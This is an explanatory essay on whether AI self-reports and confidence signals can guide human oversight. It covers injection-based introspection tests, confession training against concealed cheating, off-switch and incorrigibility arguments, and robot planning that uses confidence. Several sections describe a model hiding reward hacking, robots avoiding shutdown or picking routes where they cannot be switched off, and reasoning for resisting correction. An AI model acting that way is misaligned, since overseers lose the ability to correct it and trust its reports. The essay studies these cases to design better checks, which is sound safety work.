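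Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise.

An engineer learns little from a detector with these rates unless it reports an injection. Suppose a model detects one injection in five and never raises a false alarm, and there is a 50 percent chance that an injection took place. If the model reports an injection, there certainly was one, but if it reports none, the probability of an injection falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

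Whether a model raises false alarms also depends on the question. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20 percent of the time without an injection and 42 percent with one. Only 2 of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. Models with only the initial stage of training reported injections no more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

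In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" as the model's reply where the word made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the reply an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the reply as intentional. The model's account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but an outsider could change that state and make the model claim responsibility for something it had not chosen.

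Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both models detected many injections and raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also cites evidence that models use separate mechanisms to detect and identify injections. A model may therefore be right that something is wrong but invent the explanation. If a model reports that training is going badly "because the labels are inconsistent", an engineer should trust the warning more than the reason.

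Reports also change with conditions that are unrelated to the injected state. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document with information about introspection lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent but raised a Qwen model's accuracy. The same paper cites an experiment in which removing the internal directions that make a model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The model's training to refuse had apparently kept it from reporting much of what it detected.

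### Rewarding confessions

Training may be able to elicit reports as well as suppress them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second message, called a confession, after its answer. The confession is supposed to say how well the model followed the letter and spirit of its instructions, and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer.

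Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and its answer earns a reward of 1. If it would lose that reward by admitting that it cheated, training would teach it not to admit it. Under confession training, it keeps the 1 and can earn more by admitting what it did. Rewarding the confession separately from the answer removes the penalty for honesty but does not discourage cheating.

The model often admitted to misbehaviour that it had left out of its answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the average chance that the model would misbehave and not confess at 4.4 percent. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked 22 percent of its misbehaviour.

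Confession training assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. The researchers found some support for this, especially when the misbehaviour was blatant. If a model could more easily persuade the judge with a false confession, training would favour false confessions. The judge also has to know what happened, so the method relies on an outside check, just as rewards for calibrated confidence do.

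A confession can't reveal a mistake that the model doesn't recognise. A household robot that had learnt from its sensor to stand in the shower could honestly report that it had done nothing wrong, because by its own estimates it had done what it should. Confessions are better suited to detecting a model that knowingly exploited its reward than one that learnt something false from it.

### Stated confidence and hidden states

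Even without an attacker who rewords the questions, a model's stated confidence can differ widely from an estimate based on its internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight reasoning models to answer factual questions and state their confidence from 1 to 100. They also trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's activations, taken after it finishes reasoning and before it answers, to predict whether the answer will be correct.

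The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated confidence by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives ten answers with 90 percent confidence and four are correct, the gap for that group is 0.5. On four sets of questions, the stated confidence had 5 to 38 times the probe's error. On one hard set, where Qwen3-14B got only 6.6 percent of its answers right, its stated confidence had an error of 0.661 and the probe had an error of 0.075.

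The model's statements also contradicted one another. When several answers to a question exclude each other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for its confidence in such answers, and the total averaged 2.29. A reader who saw only one of these answers could not have noticed the contradiction.

To bring the model's stated confidence closer to the internal signal, the researchers collected the model's own responses, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. In one response, the model had wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85 percent confidence. The probe's estimate was 66 percent, so the researchers changed the number to 66 but did not correct the answer.

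After training, the total of the model's stated probabilities for mutually exclusive answers fell to 1.38, and the share of questions with a total above 2 fell from 33.3 to 13.3 percent. Calibration error on kinds of questions not used in training dropped from 0.542 to 0.113. The model's stated probabilities were much better but still inconsistent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers cannot add up to more than 1.

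A better confidence estimate in the final answer doesn't guarantee that it matches the confidence stated earlier in the response. Xi and colleagues also tested an existing method that trains only the final confidence. In 28.0 percent of the responses that also stated a confidence during the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. With the probe's estimates in both places, the share was 0.1 percent.

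The internal signal is also limited, because it mainly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. For telling right from wrong among several answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67. The model that had learnt from the probe also remained confident. Making a model's reports match its internal signal therefore doesn't help when that signal is high for a wrong answer.

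*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared internal and external signals of success in agents that work through a task in several steps. Three small open-weight models wrote shell commands, database queries and Python programs. Across the nine combinations of model and task, a probe of the models' activations when they chose their actions predicted success with an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.842. The probabilities of the tokens they wrote had an AUROC between 0.454 and 0.702.

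In eight of the nine combinations, this probe also did better than a measure of how far the activations moved from step to step. That measure resembles the policy drift in experience trust, since both track change over time. The comparison suggests that the content of an agent's internal state predicts success better than its steadiness does, at least within a single task.

The study's results are narrower than its title, which asks whether agents know when they succeed. Mammen and colleagues trained their probes on the outcomes of past tasks, and a probe can find information that the agent never uses. They also didn't ask the agents how confident they were, so their comparison doesn't show how much an agent's own report would have added.

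### Imitation and privileged access

A sceptic can explain most self-reports as imitation. Models train on text in which people describe their thoughts, and they produce similar text when asked about their own. This would account for details that Lindsey could not verify, such as Claude Opus 4.1's statement that an injected thought felt "artificially placed". It would also help explain why models so often name the wrong concept. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right, which fits the idea that models' confidence statements partly imitate how people talk.

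Imitation alone doesn't explain why models detect injections, because the prompt is the same whether or not a researcher has injected a vector. Researchers cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* add that a vector for "dust" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. If the vector only made the word more likely, the model would talk about dust without reporting an injection. To report one, it has to respond to the fact that something unusual has happened.

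*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict them from the same records of that behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them. When the researchers altered a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself also changed. The researchers conclude that the models have privileged access, or information about themselves that an outsider with the same records lacks.

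A sceptic can reply that the model may work out what it would say and then describe the result, which no other predictor can do as well because none has the same parameters. On this view, the report does contain extra information, but the model may not have inspected itself to get it. The difference may not matter to an engineer who wants to predict the model's behaviour.

A model can work out how it would answer a question now, but its parameters don't record how training produced them. They may not show whether the training labels were true or whether last week's updates helped. The evidence supports the claim that models have limited access to their momentary states and learned tendencies. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell how reliable its learning process is, so the evidence doesn't yet support that claim.

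Researchers could test whether a model has privileged access to the quality of its own learning. They would fine-tune copies of the model on data with different shares of false labels, then ask each copy how reliable its training had been. A second model would estimate the same thing from the copies' answers to ordinary questions. If the copies' own estimates were more accurate, that would show privileged access. The copies could still misjudge their training if the false labels were consistent, since learning from those can look much like learning from true ones.

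### Relying on a model to rate its own work

Companies already use AI models to report on how much those models contribute to AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development, with an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead. The share was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads." Anthropic cautions that its own models made the ratings.

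The index describes work rather than an internal state, so the ratings don't have to involve introspection. They do have to be accurate, and a fairly small error could change the result a great deal. If Claude led 15 percent of the work, and the rating model correctly counted all of it but also wrongly counted 13 percent of the rest, the index would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13, or about 26 percent.

A constant error rate could not explain the rise. If the rating model had also wrongly counted 13 percent of other work in February, the index would have been at least 13 percent then, but it was below 1 percent. The error rate might have grown over those six months, though, if the rating model changed or if Claude's work came to look more independent than it was. Related models may also make the same mistakes about what counts as leading a project, in which case using several of them as raters would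 not reveal the error.

People who had not seen the ratings could check them by rating a random sample of tasks themselves. With 200 tasks and a true share near 26 percent, their estimate would usually fall within about 6 percentage points of the share they would find by rating every task, which would be close enough to tell 26 percent from 15 percent.

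## What a confidence signal can safely decide

People can check only a sample of what a learning system does, so an engineer would like to use the system's confidence to choose what to check. No known confidence signal is reliable enough to replace her judgement, but an unreliable one may still help if she limits which decisions depend on it.

Someone supervising a household robot could have it pause or ask for help when its learning confidence drops, and still inspect its work as often as before. If she instead takes high confidence as a reason to skip inspections, and checks the work only after confidence drops, a faulty signal does far more damage, because the robot's mistakes go uninspected for as long as its confidence stays high.

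### What a drop means, and what no drop means

Suppose 5 percent of the robot's learning periods are harmful, and its confidence drops in 80 percent of those and in 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 are harmful, and confidence drops in 40 of them. It also drops in 95 of the 950 harmless periods. The probability of harm is therefore 40/135, or about 30 percent, after a drop and 10/865, or about 1.2 percent, without one.

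The harmful periods might stop causing drops, perhaps because the false rewards have become steady or because someone has learnt to hide them. The 95 false alarms would continue, but the 905 periods without a drop would now include all 50 harmful ones, so the probability of harm without a drop would be 5.5 percent. This is slightly above the base rate of 5 percent because all the drops would now occur in harmless periods. The engineer would also see fewer drops (95 instead of 135) and might conclude that the robot's learning had improved.

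How much this matters depends on what else she does. Suppose that an inspection catches 90 percent of harmful periods, whether or not the signal catches them, and that stopping after the signal drops prevents the harm.

| Policy | Harmful periods missed if the signal works | Harmful periods missed if it has failed | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect everything and ignore the signal | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
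| Inspect everything and stop after a drop | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Inspect only after a drop | 14 | 50 | 135 if it works, 95 if it has failed |

If she uses the failed signal only as a reason to stop, she is no worse off than before, apart from 95 needless pauses. Using it as permission to continue lets through ten times as many harmful periods as inspection alone. The first use is safer only while she keeps inspecting. If months without a drop in confidence make her careless, she has started to treat the signal as permission without meaning to.

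Skipping inspections when confidence is high can still be sensible if the potential harm is small. Suppose a harmful period does damage equal to the cost of 50 inspections. Inspecting one high-confidence period then prevents harm worth 0.9 × 0.012 × 50, or about half the cost of an inspection, so the operator should skip it. But if the signal has failed, the same inspection would prevent harm worth about two and a half times its cost. The decision therefore depends on the 1.2 percent rate of harm in high-confidence periods, which the operator can't learn from the signal.

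### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for letting low confidence trigger a stop comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). The paper analyses a robot that has the goal of satisfying a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

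Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that she knows which but the robot doesn't. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

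Deferring helps only when the robot would have made a mistake, so the robot expects less gain from it as it becomes more confident. If the robot wrongly puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, it values acting at 9.8 and deferring at 9.9, a gain of only 0.1. The true gain is still 4, but the robot decides by its own estimate, so it would act without deferring if waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5.

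Human error makes overconfidence more serious. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e to the robot with the correct estimate, so it defers rather than acts if e is below 0.4. The overconfident robot defers only if e is below 0.01. Someone who is wrong 5 percent of the time could therefore stop the robot with the correct estimate but not the overconfident one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the beliefs and the kind of human irrationality.

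The person may also know less than the robot. If the robot smells gas and she doesn't, she may stop it from opening the windows in winter. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), such private information can make a robot avoid shutdown even when it acts optimally on behalf of a perfectly rational human. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less often, although it never lowers the payoff they can expect.

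Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it can create, especially when it has many options. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In their model, a robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The uncertainty of a household robot that has learnt from a false shower reading does not match the evidence, so its incentive to defer is weakest when it most needs correcting.

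### When uncertainty doesn't lead to deference

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only she knows. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it prefers that action whatever θ is.

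This robot is completely unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, and her average result is about −1 even if she gives the best possible instructions. When Carey programs the robot directly to obey shutdown orders, the person can average 0.9, since she gains 1 when the robot works and loses nothing when it doesn't. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can switch it off, it takes that route.

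Carey also shows how a check for misspecification can pass when it should fail. In this check, a robot watches a person's choices for a while and acts independently only if its model predicted them accurately. Suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions are perfect and it passes the check. It then performs the bad one every time, because of the same error that let it pass.

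Carey recommends a small shutdown module that has verifiable code and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. For a robot with a trust variable, this would mean that low trust can add a reason to stop, but high trust can never block an order to stop.

### Fully updated deference

A more capable robot might foresee that it will become less uncertain. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that this prospect gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown now.

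Suppose a robot thinks its owner wants either a vegetable garden or a flower garden, each with probability 0.5. The right garden is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so choosing one, or planting half of each, is worth 5 on average. The owner knows what she wants and would make a garden worth 7 by herself, so letting her switch the robot off is better than having it plant now. But the robot can get 10 if it avoids being switched off, watches her until it knows which garden she wants, and then plants that one.

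If she does want vegetables or flowers, this may turn out well. If she wants a lawn, which the robot has never considered, it will settle on one of its two hypotheses and dig up the grass. Arbital considers giving the robot doubts that no observation could resolve, but finds that this doesn't help, because once the robot has learnt all it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and treats the average as a fixed goal.

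Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to this argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said that a well-designed robot should never rule out what people really want, and that a robot whose final goal was only 0.1 percent off might still serve people much better than their own efforts would. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so a robot that is uncertain about what people want should ask whether it may wait, unless waiting is sure to be harmless.

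Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops learning once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He argued that the robot can defend itself in advance because it foresees that moment. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write to end far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

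Russell's answer is convincing as long as the robot's hypotheses include something close to the truth. But he accepts that a robot with a fixed goal would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and a robot whose hypotheses exclude the truth from the start can end up behaving the same way. Engineers want a safety signal partly for cases where the hypotheses exclude the truth. The problem doesn't arise for the robots in the published trust experiments, because they don't plan around an off switch, but it would arise for a system that did.

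*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates deference from uncertainty. It proves that no single reward can make an agent accept correction in every environment of a certain class, where the agent can shut down or permanently replace its own rewards. Shutting down gives no further reward, while the replacement gives more than twice the highest ordinary reward, so an agent that maximizes its total reward will prefer the replacement.

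Nayebi therefore gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority, starting with deference and then keeping the off switch accessible. The task comes last, so a high estimate of its value cannot outweigh an order to stop. This guarantee depends on designers having specified the higher objectives correctly. A robot that confuses shutting down with another action, as in Carey's example, could still fail to obey.

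### Robots that notice when a person surprises them

Low confidence has proved useful in robots that compare their predictions with what people do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small flying robot that has to cross a room without hitting someone who is walking there. The robot has a model of where she wants to go, which assigns a value Q to each step she could take. It predicts a step with probability proportional to

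exp(β · Q)

where β is the robot's confidence in the model. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at high values she almost always takes the best one.

The robot learns β by watching her. Suppose she can walk straight on or take a detour whose value is lower by 1. The probability that she takes the detour is about 0.00005 if β = 10 and 0.49 if β = 0.05. One detour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of low confidence by more than 10,000, while each step straight ahead only roughly doubles the odds in favour of high confidence. As a result, the robot loses confidence quickly and regains it slowly, as the evidence warrants.

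When confidence is low, the predictions spread over more of the room and the robot leaves a wider margin. It rejects any path point where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the robot's flight around each recording with inferred, fixed high and fixed low confidence. They tested three situations:

- When the robot knew the person's goal and nothing was in her way, the three versions were about equally safe.
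- When she walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the version with inferred confidence almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner. Both fixed versions came closer to her.
- When she headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the version with inferred confidence was several seconds faster.

The low-confidence robot did poorly near the spill, which shows that constant caution was not the safest policy. One possible reason is that a prediction spread over the whole room doesn't help the robot guess where the person will go next. The robot flew around recordings, so the person could not react to it, and the experiment covered only one person at a time.

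*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to learning. A robot arm carries a cup, and people push the arm to show how they want it to move. For each push, the robot estimates the probability that one of its hypotheses explains the push, and scales its update by that probability. If the probability is 0.1, the robot changes its goal a tenth as much as usual. This "situational confidence" works like a trust variable, but it depends on what a person does instead of on how steady the robot's errors are.

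In a study with 12 people, a robot whose confidence could change made fewer lasting mistakes than one with fixed confidence when people corrected something it had no concept of, such as the angle of the cup (p = 0.001). When the robot had the relevant concept, the difference was not significant. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. Low confidence kept the robot from learning something false, but the robot still did not learn what they wanted.

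High confidence was less trustworthy. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot had no way to represent. When their route ignored a nearby laptop, the robot's confidence was rightly low. But some routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and then the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A designer who let the robot act on that confidence would have let it carry coffee close to people whenever no laptop was around.

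Bobu and colleagues warn that this is harder to detect with a richer set of hypotheses, because some wrong hypothesis is more likely to fit. More varied demonstrations help, since a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to fit them all. The robot's low confidence was sometimes misleading too. People found it hard to demonstrate the mathematically best way to keep the cup near the table, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure about a goal it could represent.

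Later systems use confidence to adjust formal safety checks. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, infer how well a person's behaviour fits a model in which human and robot influence each other. On recorded traffic, their monitor was less cautious than traditional methods. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a robot that switches between high and low confidence after observing a person's actions.

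A safety filter that relies on a robot's world model can confidently classify a danger as safe when the model has never encountered it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this by treating high uncertainty in the model as a hazard in itself. The resulting filter steered a robot arm away from both known and unknown failures.

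*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead bases a robot's caution on its observed prediction errors. The robot compares the state it predicted with the state it infers from its latest observation, and judges safety by the worst state within the range of recent errors. This is more reliable than the model's own confidence. But the inferred state also depends on how the robot interprets its sensors, so a danger its model cannot represent might produce no error.

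In the tests by Fisac and by Bobu, people's movements came from outside the learner and could show that its predictions were wrong. VPES has no such outside check when the rewards are false. The tests therefore support confidence signals that compare predictions with a trustworthy source, but they provide little evidence about signals that only measure steadiness.

### Confidence thresholds for human review

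For language models, the simplest version of stop-and-ask is a threshold on the model's stated confidence, with a person reviewing every decision below it. If a wrong decision costs as much as 20 reviews, the model should send the reviewer any case with more than a 5 percent chance of error. A model that reports 97 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time would send none of these cases.

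A small 2026 study tested such thresholds on 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stated confidence was a useful guide on structured question answering but had little value on software-engineering tasks. This may be partly because a software repair involves many steps, any of which can fail without making the final code look doubtful. The study's author trusts the difference between the two domains more than the exact figures, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a threshold that works for question answering may not work for an agent that writes programs.

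Asking a person also helps only if that person knows more than the system. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people answered 28.4 percent of an AI system's low-confidence cases correctly, while the system alone answered 37.7 percent correctly. Handing those cases to people would have added about 93 mistakes per 1,000. When people also saw the system's two best answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3 percent, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions rather than because they caught errors.

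*Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* reports a more favourable result from testing language models on 300 invented credit applications. Small changes to the applications flipped decisions 69 percent less often when the model's stated uncertainty, rather than simple rules, determined which cases went to a person. The rates of review were similar. But the experiment had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it measured their consistency but not their accuracy.

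### When stopping does harm

In the base-rate example, the robot pauses needlessly 95 times and prevents 40 harmful periods. This is worthwhile if a harmful period is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless pause, which will often be true. But repeated false alarms tempt people to ignore the signal or lower the threshold, and anyone who can disturb the rewards can cause more false alarms.

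A robot can stop learning, stop following a person's instructions, or stop moving, and these have different risks. If it stops only its learning, it can stay stuck with a bad policy, as the suppression-only agent may have done. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot assisting a person might dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on, but this is risky too. If the person pushes a cup of hot coffee away from her body, and the robot has no concept of her body, it would dismiss her push and keep bringing the coffee closer. It should instead stop moving and ask, which Bobu and colleagues recommend when a person and a robot work on a task together.

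Stopping all movement isn't always safe either. Russell mentions a robot that blocks a railway track while it waits for permission. Suppose a robot's confidence drops, and continuing has a 30 percent chance of causing 100 units of damage, for an expected damage of 30. If halting would cause 5 units of damage in a corridor and 200 on a level crossing, the robot should halt in the corridor but move off the crossing before halting. The confidence signal is the same in both places, so it can't determine the response alone.

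Designers need to choose and test a safe fallback for each situation before a robot needs it. A household robot might put down whatever it is carrying, move out of the way and call someone. The fallback should not depend on anything the robot learnt during the period in doubt, because a fault in that learning could also affect the fallback.

### What would justify a wider licence

An engineer who wants to inspect an agent less when its confidence is high has to know how often harm occurs during those periods. She can estimate this by auditing a random sample of them, with someone who can't see the signal labelling each one as harmful or not. If she audits only after confidence drops, she learns how many alarms are false but misses any harm that occurs while confidence stays high.

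In the base-rate example, 200 audits of high-confidence periods would find about 2 harmful periods if the signal works and about 11 if it has failed. If she withdraws the licence whenever she finds 6 or more, she will make the wrong decision roughly 3 or 4 percent of the time in either case. This assumes that the auditors recognise harm when they see it. She also has to repeat the audit when the robot, its training or its surroundings change.

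The labels must come from evidence that the learner doesn't produce. This could mean looking at the kitchen floor, measuring the shower's water use, or asking people who were not involved in the training. Decoupled feedback would help where someone can judge the robot's work from a place that a sensor fault doesn't affect.

She also needs tests with feedback that is steady but false, because a high overall detection rate can hide poor detection of steady faults. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful periods come from irregular faults and 10 from steady ones, and confidence drops in 38 of the 40 but only 2 of the 10. The overall detection rate is 80 percent. If she then repairs the loose cables that cause the irregular faults, only the steady faults remain, and the rate falls to 20 percent.

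To measure this, she could fix a copy of the robot's sensor at its maximum in one room, reverse the rewards for one chore, or mislabel one kind of object every time. The faults should begin after training has settled, since a new learner's confidence is changing anyway. Matched runs with true feedback would show how often confidence drops without a fault. If it dropped in 48 of 60 faulty runs and in 6 of 60 matched runs, she would have evidence that the signal detects faults of this kind, and could skip some inspections where mistakes would do little harm. The result would not cover faults she didn't think to plant, so she would still have to audit some high-confidence periods at random.
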